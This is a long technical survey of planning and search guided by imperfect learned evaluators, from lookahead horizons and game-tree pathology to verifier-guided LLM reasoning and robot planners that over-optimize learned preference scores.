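Every plan starts in s₀, so the last term doesn't affect which plan is best. Maximizing H steps of shaped reward is therefore the same as maximizing H steps of true reward with Φ as the score of the final state. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) uses this identity to connect seemingly different methods. With H = 1, the objective becomes one-step selection by r + γΦ(s′), which is optimal if Φ is the optimal value. With an unlimited horizon and a bounded Φ, it becomes the original task.

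The term γᴴΦ(s_H) is the same leftover that distorts training when a developer cuts episodes short without setting Φ to 0 at the last state. In planning, it's the only information about what lies beyond the horizon, so setting it to 0 would make the agent ignore everything after that point. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon et al., 2024) derives how long an episode must be before the leftover cannot change the best policy. If rewards and potentials lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, and the best policy beats the runner-up by 0.1, the paper's condition requires about 690 steps.

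Sun and colleagues tested intermediate horizons by training policies on shaped rewards, with Φ learned from expert demonstrations. The policies learned from real experience in the simulator, so errors in a learned model could not affect the results. On four control tasks with continuous actions, good performance required a horizon of about 20–30% of the full episode. With a horizon of 1, the policies learned very little because the evaluator was too inaccurate.

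### How quickly the evaluator's error shrinks

Efroni and colleagues show that looking H steps ahead amounts to one-step selection with an improved evaluator. To improve it, one replaces each state's score with the best available reward plus γ times the next state's score, and repeats this H − 1 times. Each round shrinks the largest possible error by a factor of γ. Putting the reduced error into Singh and Yee's limit for state scores gives a maximum loss of

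2γᴴε / (1 − γ)

where ε is the largest error of the original evaluator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise attributes the benefit of deep lookahead to this repeated shrinking.

The factor γᴴ falls slowly when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, 20 steps reduce the error only to 82% of its original size, and halving it takes 69 steps. At γ = 0.9, 20 steps reduce it to 12%. Mathematical reasoning usually has no discounting, so the factor stays at 1 for any number of steps.

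The evaluator's influence fades only relative to rewards the planner can reach. If no plan earns a reward within H steps, γᴴ shrinks every plan's total by the same factor, so the evaluator alone determines the choice. This happens, for example, when a planner searches 20 steps of a proof whose only reward comes at step 50.

How often the agent consults the evaluator also matters. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, prove a limit for an agent that carries out all H steps before planning again. With a perfect model and a perfect search, it is

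2γᴴε / (1 − γᴴ)

With γ = 0.99, H = 20 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.09, while the limit for replanning at every step is 1.64. The latter is higher because an agent that keeps replanning can repeat the same mistake at every step.

Replanning can do much better than its limit suggests. Sun and colleagues construct a task in which good states carry no penalty, bad states carry a penalty of 1 per step, and the agent can move to either kind at any time. Their evaluator rates the bad states slightly better. An agent that looks one step ahead moves to a bad state every time. An agent that looks two steps ahead plans to visit a good state and then a bad one. If it carries out the whole plan, it lands in a bad state every second step. If it replans after every step, it keeps postponing the bad state and never incurs a penalty.

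Bertsekas also gives a more optimistic result than these limits. He shows that one-step lookahead is equivalent to a step of Newton's method, a fast way of solving equations, so near the optimum the loss can shrink with the square of the evaluator's error. For example, suppose an agent has to bring a number x to 0 by adding u to it, and each step adds a penalty of x² + u². The lowest possible total penalty is 1.618x², where x is the starting value. If the evaluator scores every final state 0, an agent that looks one step ahead leaves x unchanged, because changing it would only add to the penalty it can foresee, and its total penalty grows without limit. An agent that looks two steps ahead halves x each time, for a total penalty of 1.667x², 3% above the minimum.

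For discounted tasks with finitely many states and actions, Bertsekas adds that a long enough horizon makes behaviour exactly optimal, whatever the evaluator's error. The result assumes that the planner knows the environment and finds the best plan. If transitions are random, that plan must specify what to do after each possible outcome.

### Errors in the model

A learned model adds errors of its own, and these grow with the horizon. Let m be the largest error in the probabilities that the model assigns to next states, in total variation distance. After t simulated steps, the predicted distribution of states can be wrong by up to tm. If rewards and evaluator scores lie between 0 and 1, the full limit from Sikchi and colleagues is

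(2 / (1 − γᴴ)) · [m(Σ tγᵗ + Hγᴴ) + p/2 + γᴴε]

where t runs from 0 to H − 1 and p is how far the planner's chosen plan falls short of the best one in the model. The table uses γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and p = 0.

| Horizon H | Perfect model, replanning every step | Perfect model, replanning every H steps | Model error m = 0.001, replanning every H steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| 5 | 1.90 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
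| 20 | 1.64 | 0.09 | 2.10 |

With a perfect model, a longer horizon always lowers the limit. With the small model error, the limit is lowest at five steps and is almost back to its starting value by 20. These are worst cases, but they show why the best horizon depends on whether the evaluator or the model is less accurate. The guarantee weakens further if developers keep retraining the evaluator as the policy changes. For repeated rounds of one-step improvement, *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) cites a long-run limit of 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the evaluator's error, or 19,800 times the error at γ = 0.99.

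Another way to shorten the horizon is to plan with a lower discount factor than the task's own. Nan Jiang and colleagues analysed this in 2015 for planners that use a learned model and no final score. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recounts that intermediate discount factors worked best, and that the best value rose as the model became more accurate. A planner with a high discount factor has more policies that could turn out to be optimal, so, as with the optimizer's curse in reranking, it's more likely to pick one that looks good only because of the model's mistakes.

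*POMRL* (2022) describes the same trade-off in terms of an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. More data or better prior knowledge of the environment made a longer horizon worthwhile. One horizon may not suit every state, so Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, learned how much model error builds up around each state and planned further ahead where it was small. This made policy learning more efficient than in their baselines.

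### Quiet positions

Even with a perfect model, a program must decide where to stop looking ahead. In his 1950 paper on computer chess, Claude Shannon argued that a program should apply its evaluation formula only in fairly quiet positions. If White captures a queen and the search stops there, White appears to be a queen ahead, even though Black will recapture on the next move. Chess programs therefore continue the search through captures and other forcing moves before they score a position.

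Stopping at a fixed depth can also make a program throw material away. Hans Berliner described this "horizon effect" in the 1970s. A program about to lose a bishop may give up a pawn because this delays the bishop's capture past the last move it examines. On its next turn it may give up another pawn for the same reason. Replanning doesn't help, since each new search stops at the same depth.

The 1996 version of the backgammon program TD-Gammon used another remedy. It searched only a move or two ahead, because the dice make the number of possibilities grow so quickly. It then played each line on for several moves with a simple policy before the evaluator scored the resulting position. Bertsekas credits much of the program's strength to these rollouts.

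### When deeper search makes decisions worse

In the late 1970s, people generally assumed that deeper search gave better decisions. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) described an infinite class of games in which searching deeper makes decisions more and more random. Donald Beal independently found the same effect, which became known as search pathology.

A small calculation shows how searching deeper can increase errors. Suppose a game has two moves in every position, and each final position is independently a win for the player to move with probability 0.618. An earlier position is a win if at least one move leads to a loss for the opponent, so this probability keeps the share of winning positions the same at every level. If the evaluator misjudges 10% of the final positions at random, a search two levels deep misjudges 14% of positions, one of six levels misjudges 25%, and one of ten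 levels misjudges 39%. A single wrong score can make a lost position look won, and a deeper search depends on more scores.

This is consistent with the lookahead limit, which concerns the largest possible error. An evaluator that sometimes scores a loss as a win has the largest error possible in such a game. Without discounting, search never shrinks that error and can make mistakes more frequent.

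This pathology is mostly absent from chess and checkers. Zuckerman et al. note that in popular games deeper search has almost always produced stronger programs. The main reason is that strong positions in real games usually lead to other strong positions, whereas the calculation treats neighbouring positions as independent. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Nau found in a simulation that strong dependence between neighbouring positions can eliminate the pathology. Judea Pearl gave another reason in 1983, which is that real games contain traps that end the game early, and a search that reaches one gets the true result without needing the evaluator.

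*Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) reports that pathology can also occur in single-agent search, where there is no opponent. A developer should therefore check whether a deeper search improves decisions in the task before relying on it.

### Searching where the evaluator is unreliable

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured these effects in MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model and uses it in a tree search. The tests covered eight tasks, including Go, Atari games and simulated robot control. In most of them, searching two steps deep during training did about as well as searching much deeper. Planning helped mainly by providing better training targets and more useful experience. Agents that searched only during training reached 90% of full MuZero's score.

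Searching more after training helped little. Full MuZero scored 7.4 percentage points higher than agents that acted without search, but its median score was 4.7 points lower with 625 simulations per move than with the usual budget. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator raised scores by a median of only about 2 points, so model error was not the only problem.

Breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn, isolated the evaluator's errors. Its performance collapsed even with the true simulator, when the evaluator was the only learned part it used. In the puzzle game Sokoban, which has five actions, trying each action once and taking the highest-scoring one did much worse than following the policy without any search. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the evaluator was less accurate for actions the policy rarely took. MuZero's usual search avoids many of these actions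 because the policy guides it towards likely ones, but it can still try them if it runs enough simulations. On new mazes in a small version of Pac-Man, scores began to fall at 125 simulations with the learned model and at 3,125 with the true simulator.

Planning can also make the evaluator harder to train. Sikchi and colleagues collect experience with a planner but train the evaluator to estimate the value of a separate policy. If the planner and the policy behave differently, the evaluator has to learn the policy's value from the planner's data, and its errors can accumulate. Their method reduces this problem by keeping the planner's actions close to the policy's.

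### Recent evidence on horizons and final scores

Newer learned models still have a limited useful horizon. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a test on four control tasks that changed only the planning horizon, without retraining the model. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, returns on three of the tasks were between 8.8% and 85.8% lower than at the usual setting of 6, and planning took three to five times as long. The agent replanned at every step, so it never carried out a full 20-step plan, but errors late in the simulation could still change its first action.

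Choosing the model with the most accurate predictions may not improve planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three saved versions of LeWorldModel on a task with two rooms. The version with the smallest one-step prediction error was the worst of the three at long-horizon planning. One possible explanation is that its sharper predictions led the planner to choose near-maximal actions, which a score applied only at the end does not penalize. The versions also differed in how much past information they used, and three versions are too few to separate the causes.

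Tao and Wang (2026), in *Learning-Guided Planning in Large Dynamic Action Spaces*, show that an action's value can depend heavily on what follows it. In their task, a vehicle has to recharge 250 wireless sensors before their batteries run out, and it starts with about 1,125 possible stops. In 32 situations, Tao and Wang ranked the same candidate stops twice, with a different fixed policy taking over after the stop each time. The average rank correlation was 0.0067, so a stop's rank under one policy was almost unrelated to its rank under the other. An evaluator trained on one policy's results could therefore be accurate and still be useless for choosing actions when another policy takes over. The test covered only short horizons and two policies, so other tasks may depend less on the continuation.

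The planner proposes up to 32 stops, runs an exact simulator forward from each, and scores the last state of each simulated sequence with a learned evaluator. The sequences average about two steps. This search kept about 3.5 more sensors alive (1.4 percentage points) than taking the proposal policy's first choice. A budget of 32 simulated steps per decision gave no clear benefit. The gain was 1.3 points at 128 steps, and increasing the budget to 2,048 brought no measurable further improvement.

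Good proposals mattered more than the search. When Tao and Wang replaced the proposal policy with random proposals, sensor survival fell by 8.8 points. They also retrained the evaluator on the planner's own episodes, which improved its rankings in offline tests but did not change how many sensors survived.

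## Guiding text generation step by step with a verifier

A planner that works on text doesn't have to learn a model of its environment, because the result of adding a step is always known. Its mistakes come from the language model that proposes steps and the evaluator that scores them. Researchers usually call an evaluator of reasoning a verifier.

### Beam search over reasoning steps

In each round of beam search, the generator extends b partial solutions into K longer texts, and the search keeps the b texts with the highest scores. The rounds repeat until all b are complete. With b = 8 and K = 64, the generator writes eight continuations of each partial solution, and the search keeps one text in eight.

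Searching step by step can take far less computation than reranking. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and the generator gets each step right half the time and can't recover from a wrong one. About one complete solution in a million is right, so reranking needs around a million candidates. A step-by-step search with a perfect verifier needs about two tries per step, or 40 in total.

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this advantage for a search that ranks partial texts by the generator's own probabilities and uses an evaluator only at the end. The guarantee requires a strong condition, that at every length the opening of the best solution is more probable than any other text of that length. The paper also constructs a case without this condition in which a beam of width 1 loses the best solution at least 75% of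 the time, however many samples it draws.

A learned verifier's mistakes do more harm in beam search than in reranking. A reranker that underrates a good solution loses only that solution. In beam search, a low score for an early partial text removes every solution it could have led to, and the verifier can make this mistake in every round. If each round has a 95% chance of keeping at least one partial text that can still lead to the right answer, the chance of keeping one through 20 rounds is 36%.

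*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses what happens within a round. A text that isn't viable can rank first through a lucky error, and a weak generator produces many such texts. Suppose a single viable text is better than all the others by two standard deviations of the verifier's noise. It ranks first 82% of the time among 4 candidates, 59% among 16 and 38% among 64. If the number of viable texts grows in proportion, to four among 16, one of them ranks first 94% of the time. More candidates therefore help if they include enough viable ones and the errors are independent, but they may not help if the verifier scores a whole family of similar texts too highly. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) applies the optimizer's curse to beam search, which picks a winner in every round, not just at the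 end.

### An early lead that disappears

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, which generates complete solutions independently. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators on GSM8K and MATH. The verifiers were a value model that learned from final answers and a process reward model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels. They describe the latter as a judge of step correctness, although its labels come from rollouts.

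Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right. On GSM8K, search with the process reward model had coverage more than 20 percentage points higher than repeated sampling when each method returned one solution. Search was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with the value model at four solutions. At 32 solutions, it led search with the value model by about 20 points and search with the process reward model by nearly 30.

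The comparison favored beam search, which drew eight candidates per step for every solution it kept, while repeated sampling drew one. Part of beam search's early lead therefore reflects extra computation. When each method returned 32 solutions, beam search trailed despite that advantage.

The table shows the lead of value-guided search over repeated sampling on MATH with DeepSeekMath, in percentage points of coverage.

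| Solutions returned | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |

The early lead is largest on moderately difficult problems, consistent with what Snell and colleagues reported in 2024. A likely reason is that a single attempt often solves an easy problem, while on the hardest problems the generator rarely produces a useful step for the verifier to select. The loss at 32 solutions grows steadily with difficulty. It is also larger on unfamiliar problems, reaching 32.8 points on Level 5 when the training data contained no Level 5 problems.

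### Where the right solutions go

To find the cause of the failures, Yu and colleagues examined the problems that value-guided search did not solve with b = 8 and K = 64. They completed each partial text several times and counted it as viable if any completion reached the right answer. They attributed a failure to the generator if some round produced no viable text, and to selection if viable texts existed but the verifier kept none. Selection accounted for 77.1% to 88.6% of the failures, depending on the generator and the problems.

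These figures probably overstate how many problems a better verifier would solve. On MATH, each partial text was completed 16 times, so one with a 5% chance of success had a 56% chance of counting as viable. Even if the verifier had kept such a text, the problem would often have gone unsolved.

The verifier nevertheless ranked texts poorly enough that randomness helped. Yu and colleagues randomly sampled which texts to keep, favouring high scores, instead of always keeping the top-scoring ones. On MATH, the share of rounds that kept a viable text rose by 2.8 percentage points when sampling strongly favoured high scores and by 6.1 points when it was close to uniform. They did not report how many more problems the change would solve.

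### What coverage measures

Coverage is the right measure when a tool such as a proof checker or a set of program tests can check every returned solution. It also sets an upper limit on accuracy when the user receives a single answer. The results show that beam search discards many solutions that repeated sampling would have found.

These results do not show that a user would get worse answers from beam search, because someone still has to choose one of the 32 independent solutions, and an imperfect verifier may choose badly. Suppose repeated sampling produces a correct solution for 80% of problems, and the verifier picks a correct one for 75% of those. If beam search produces a correct solution for only 65% of problems but the verifier picks correctly for 95% of those, accuracy is 60% for repeated sampling and about 62% for beam search. Deciding between the two methods therefore requires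 comparing their final answers.

### When step-by-step sampling is exact

A procedure that samples its next step in proportion to the right score, instead of keeping the highest, can be exactly correct. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, start with a generator π and a weight τ for each finished text, for instance 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They want to draw each text y with probability proportional to π(y) · τ(y). With this τ, that means drawing from the generator's right answers in their usual proportions. The score they need is the value

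V(y₁…yₕ) = E[τ | the text begins with y₁…yₕ]

where the generator writes the rest. With τ equal to 0 or 1, this is the generator's chance of success from that point, which soft rollout labels estimate when the generator is also the completer. The procedure then picks each next step with probability proportional to

π(next step) · V(text with that step added)

Each step multiplies the probability of the text by π and by the ratio of the new value to the old one. Over the whole text, these ratios cancel to τ(y) divided by the value of the empty text, much as potentials cancel in shaping. That divisor is the same for all texts, so the result is exactly the target distribution.

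### How small errors grow with length

With an approximate value, the errors no longer cancel. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which a generator writes H letters, each *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability, and a text is correct if it contains no *c*. The exact values make *a* and *b* equally likely at every step. Suppose the verifier overestimates the value of every text ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε and is otherwise exact. The procedure then picks *a* with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), or 52.4% when ε is 0.1.

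Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance from the target grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it approaches its maximum of 1. Distance means the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event. The distance grows because the expected surplus of a's increases with H, while the random variation in their number increases only with √H.

With ε = 0.1 and H = 100, ε√H equals 1, but the result leaves out a constant, and the actual distance is about 0.19. At 10,000 letters the distance is about 0.98, so the output barely overlaps with the target. Every text is still right because none contains a c, so in this example the error affects only which right answers appear.

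In another example, the verifier's scores lag one step behind. Each step adds a 0 or a 1, and under the target each digit is a 1 with probability 73%. The verifier gives every text the value that was correct before its last digit was added. Both options therefore have the same score at every step, and the procedure picks 1 only half the time. The scores are never wrong by more than a factor of two, but they don't help the procedure choose between the digits.

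### Maximizing a value made for sampling

Rohatgi and colleagues also show that a maximizing search can produce text with lower reward than sampling does, even when the search uses the exact values. Each value is an average over everything the generator might write next, whereas a maximizing search requires the best result still reachable.

Suppose, for example, that a text with reward r has weight τ = 10ʳ. The generator starts with step X or step Y, each half the time. X always leads to a reward of 0.75, and Y leads to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability.

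| First step | Possible rewards | Value | Best reachable reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.75 | 5.62 | 0.75 |
| Y | 1 or 0 | (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 | 1 |

A search that keeps only the highest value chooses X and gets 0.75. The sampling procedure chooses X and Y about equally often. After Y, it reaches the reward of 1 ten times out of 11, so its average reward is about 0.83. A more accurate verifier wouldn't help the maximizing search here, because the values contain no error.

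### A search that can go back

The delayed score still says something about the previous step, which is useful to a procedure that can undo it. VGB, the algorithm that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, treats generation as a random walk over partial texts. It generalizes a method that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling from large sets. At each move, VGB stays where it is half the time. Otherwise it chooses between its options in proportion to these weights:

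add a step: π(that step) · V̂(text with the step added)

delete the last step: V̂(current text)

where V̂ is the verifier's approximate value. In the delayed example, if one ignores the moves that stay put, the walk deletes a 0 about 65% of the time and a 1 about 41% of the time. The score that gave no help in choosing a digit now helps to remove bad ones.

In the long run, the walk visits each finished text in proportion to π(y) · V̂(y). If an exact check scores the finished texts, this is the target distribution, and the verifier's errors on partial texts affect only how long the walk takes.

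The main guarantee requires such an exact check and a verifier whose score for every partial text is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. The number of moves then grows roughly as H²(1 + ε)⁴. The walk may stop on an unfinished text, so it needs around H restarts. This brings the total to order H³, which Rohatgi and colleagues say a simple change reduces to H².

A much weaker guarantee holds when the verifier's errors are small only on average over texts from the target distribution, and it doesn't require the exact check. The number of moves grows with H⁵. With H = 100, ε = 0.1 and a 10% allowance for exceptions, a good text may still be up to about 58,000 times rarer than it should be. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that a small mean squared error or a small additive error isn't enough for any efficient algorithm to give a useful guarantee. So the usual measures of a verifier's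 accuracy don't show that it is safe for this kind of sampling.

Their experiments compared VGB mostly with step-by-step sampling that can't go back. On the letter task with trained verifiers, VGB stayed closer to the target, and its advantage grew with length. In a task of completing balanced brackets, neither of two competing methods beat it on both accuracy and variety at any setting. When a small language model wrote Python test cases, VGB matched the target distribution of lengths better and did about equally well on two other measures. These gains largely required more computation. The tested version stopped at the first finished text, a shortcut that the proofs don't cover. The experiments did not include mathematical reasoning, so they don't show whether VGB would have recovered the solutions that Yu and colleagues' beam search lost.

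### Tree search against reranking

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024), Chen, White and colleagues tested how accurate a verifier must be before tree search is worthwhile. They simulated verifiers by scoring outputs against the correct answer and then inverting a chosen share of the scores. The tasks were writing database queries and writing short programs to solve school mathematics problems. Tree search did worse than reranking when at most 80% of the scores were intact, and better at around 90%. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower, mainly because it repeatedly completed partial programs to score them.

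*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* also lists 90% accuracy as a requirement for tree search. This figure is a poor general rule because random inversions are unlike the errors of a learned verifier, which may overrate the same kind of mistake every time. Chen and colleagues also tested only one form of tree search with one generator.

Later work with a learned verifier found no benefit from guided search either. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested a 7-billion-parameter generator and its matching process reward model on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Reranking eight solutions by their last score gave an average accuracy of 72.7%, compared with 71.9% for the best beam search and 71.2% for Monte Carlo tree search. Neither search method differed significantly from reranking in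 accuracy, but both generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight solutions was right on 79.8% of problems, so even reranking sometimes chose a wrong solution when a right one was available.

Beam search relies heavily on the verifier's scores for unfinished solutions, which were less reliable than its scores near the end. The correlation between the score and whether the final answer was right was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps before the end. Monte Carlo tree search completes each partial solution and uses only the scores of finished ones, which may explain why it had the best average rank among the tree searches. A search that always extended the highest-scoring partial solution, whatever its length, reached only 46.0%.

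### Where guided search keeps its lead

Better verifiers improve guided search. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained a verifier to write out its reasoning before judging each step. On 100 MATH problems, beam search scored about 5 percentage points higher with this verifier than with a conventional one built on the same model and trained on almost 90 times as many step labels. The experiment compared verifiers only within beam search, so it doesn't show whether beam search would beat reranking with the better verifier.

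Joo and Klabjan left the verifier unchanged and altered the selection rule. Their search penalizes keeping texts that resemble one another, because similar texts are likely to share scoring errors. Ordinary guided beam search had mixed results against reranking. The version with the penalty was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 combinations of generator, problem set and budget. Joo and Klabjan report average improvements of 17–35% over ordinary guided beam search, but much of this comes from two competition sets of 30 problems each, where a few extra correct answers make a large relative difference. On the two larger sets, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +4.4 points.

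The clearest case of a lasting lead over reranking with step scores comes from November 2026. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, combine a judge of step correctness with a second model that predicts whether the generator will reach the right answer. The generator proposes a step, and the method accepts it with probability

(correctness × predicted success)^α

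where a larger α makes it more selective. After five rejections it picks one of the five proposals, favouring those with higher scores. It builds five solutions independently in this way and returns their most common answer. The prediction of success lowers the score of steps that are correct but make no progress.

The table gives accuracy with a generator of 1.5 billion parameters. "Average" also includes a harder mathematics set and a set of logic puzzles.

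| Method | MATH | Science questions | Commonsense questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 70.6% | 56.0% | 35.1% | 47.9% |
| Vote of 25 solutions, weighted by verifier | 80.5% | 67.0% | 49.8% | 59.4% |
| Beam search on correctness | 77.4% | 44.8% | 31.1% | 46.0% |
| Beam search on predicted success | 80.1% | 64.8% | 49.9% | 58.7% |
| Guided sampling, α = 10 | 81.1% | 70.3% | 54.5% | 63.1% |

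Beam search results depend heavily on what the score represents. Ranking partial solutions by correctness did worse on average than taking a single sample, while ranking them by predicted success did almost as well as the weighted vote.

How the verifier's scores are used also matters. With the same verifier and correctness scores alone, beam search averaged 46.0%, voting over its finished solutions averaged 57.0%, and accepting steps at random with probabilities based on their scores averaged 61.8%.

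Guided sampling generated about as much text as the weighted vote and used roughly 15% more computation in total. Its 3.7-point lead over that vote is partly due to the second model, which the vote did not use. Its lead over the strongest competing method, a vote over beam search results, was 2.4 points. Choosing α after seeing the results favours the method slightly, but α = 5 and α = 20 also beat every competitor on average.

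Fadeeva and colleagues used a verifier trained on MATH problems. Beam search stayed competitive on MATH as they increased the budget, but larger budgets made it worse on harder mathematics and science questions. Guided sampling remained among the best methods at nearly every budget, although these tests used only 100 problems from each set.

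## Planning robot actions against a learned scorer

A robot planner searches over continuous commands, so it can always try another small variation of a plan, and may find one that a learned scorer overrates. Several recent planners take a reward learned from human preferences and sum it over simulated steps, which is an appropriate way to use a reward. Because the plans they compare all have the same length, the constant that preferences leave undetermined cancels. If such a planner still fails, the likely cause is that the score is inaccurate for some plans, rather than that the planner misinterprets what the score represents.

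Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured how much a planner of this kind exploits its scorer.

### How the planner works

The planner starts from a copied policy, a network that imitates recorded behaviour. At each control step, it does the following:

1. It runs the copied policy forward for 20 steps to get a base plan.
2. It adds random noise to the base plan to make 256 variants.
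3. It simulates each variant and adds up the learned scores, giving a total Ĵ for each plan.
4. It weights each plan in proportion to exp(Ĵ/λ) and averages the plans.
5. It executes the first action of the average plan and starts again from the new state.

The temperature λ sets how hard the planner searches. If one plan scores 1 point higher than another, it gets 1.4 times the weight at λ = 3, which Bakshi and Bose call gentle search, and practically all of the weight at λ = 0.01, which they call hard search. A very large λ weights all plans equally, which amounts to no search.

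The scorer is a small neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry formula on pairs of recorded segments. For two simulated walking robots, a cheetah and a hopper, the labels came from an existing crowdsourced dataset. For a simulated robot arm, a program labelled pairs using the true reward plus noise. Bakshi and Bose also labelled some pairs themselves, without knowing the true returns.

Three controls help locate the cause of a failure. Replacing the learned scorer with the true reward in the same planner reveals any harm from the search itself. Planning in the true simulator rules out errors in a learned model of the environment. Running the copied policy alone gives the return available without a scorer.

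### What harder search did

The table gives the average true return per episode. The arm's tasks are to open a drawer and to slide a plate.

| Task and labels | Copied policy alone | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search | Perfect scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
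| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Harder search cut true return by up to 76%, while the scorers' accuracy on held-out labels stayed between 0.75 and 0.97. The worst case in the table is the drawer task with human labels, where hard search opened the drawer in 0 of 20 runs, although the copied policy opened it in 10 of 10.

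The hopper is a less clear case because the perfect scorer also did badly there. At low temperatures, the hopper usually fell over before the episode ended. A planner that adds up only 20 steps of reward cannot account for such a fall, though adding a value for the last state could in principle have done so. On the cheetah and the two arm tasks, hard search with the perfect scorer beat the copied policy, so the losses on those tasks come from the learned scorer.

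Search helped on a window-opening task, raising the return from 295 to between 375 and 392 with every number of labels tested. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search also became safe on the drawer task, where it scored 948, but the return still fell to 319 on the plate task.

Recorded episodes show two kinds of failure. With synthetic labels, the arm moved into a corner of the workspace that the data never covered and the scorer rated highly. The scorer's estimate of the episode rose as the true return fell. With human labels, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle, and both the estimate and the true return fell. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as a closed-loop form of the optimizer's curse, in which the planner keeps choosing plans that look good only until it replans.

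### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

The drawer scorer with 500 labels ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but on the planner's own proposals, its totals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. For normally distributed quantities, that correlation corresponds to ordering about 52% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

Both figures can be true of one scorer because they come from different sets of pairs. Suppose the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 1. If the recorded segments range from clumsy to expert, their true quality might have a standard deviation of 3, and the scorer would order 90% of pairs correctly. The planner's proposals are all variations of one plan, so their true quality might have a standard deviation of only 0.1, and the same scorer would order 53% of pairs correctly.

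Conversely, the hopper scorer had a correlation of only 0.08 with the true reward of single steps in the labelled data, but 0.66 with the true returns of the proposals.

The correlation on the proposals, ρ, matters because it sets the gain from gentle search. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights, and let σ_J be the standard deviation of the proposals' true returns. For small d, the expected gain is about

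√2 · ρ · σ_J · d

This predicted the measured gain to within 6% in 11 of 13 settings. Under harder search, whole-episode return followed a curve of the form ad − bd², the shape that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-N. The correlation also depends on the states in which it is measured. The 0.07 comes from states that the copied policy visits. In most settings where search failed, the scorer ranked proposals even worse in the states that hard search reached.

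Near-ties explain why such accurate human labels did so badly. One of the researchers labelled 300 drawer pairs, agreeing with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs they could decide but unable to tell the other 55 apart. With all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and dropping 55 random pairs gave the same result. When the 55 near-ties were dropped instead, the drawer never opened. A planner choosing among slight variations of one plan depends on the order of close pairs, which the human labels lacked. Accuracy measured only on decided pairs does not show this gap.

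*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 evaluators of robot behaviour and makes a similar distinction. Average accuracy can be enough for filtering recorded data or ranking finished policies, because neither involves searching for the evaluator's mistakes. But when a policy trains on the score, even one rare kind of overrated behaviour can make the score unusable. Wan and colleagues found no shared robotics benchmark that measures how easily a search can exploit different evaluators.

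### When a gain can be guaranteed

Bakshi and Bose prove how far a planner can trust its scorer in a given state. Before the search, each of the N plans has a weight of 1/N. The search multiplies the weight of plan i by a factor wᵢ, and these factors average 1. The distance the search has moved is

s = √(average of (wᵢ − 1)²)

which is 0 for no search and about 16 when all the weight goes to one plan out of 256.

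Let Δ̂ be the promised gain, meaning the rise in the average learned score, and let Δ be the true gain. Let σ be the standard deviation, across the plans, of the scorer's error. Then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ σs

The worst error overrates each plan in proportion to the extra weight the search gives it, so the planner can guarantee a gain of Δ̂ − σs.

The theorem compares σ with σ_Ĵ, the standard deviation of the learned scores:

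- If σ ≥ σ_Ĵ, no choice of weights guarantees a gain, and the best guarantee is the 0 that comes from not searching.
- If σ < σ_Ĵ, a positive gain can be guaranteed, and the best guarantee comes from wᵢ = max(0, (Ĵᵢ − c)/λ), where c makes the factors average 1 and λ satisfies λs = σ.

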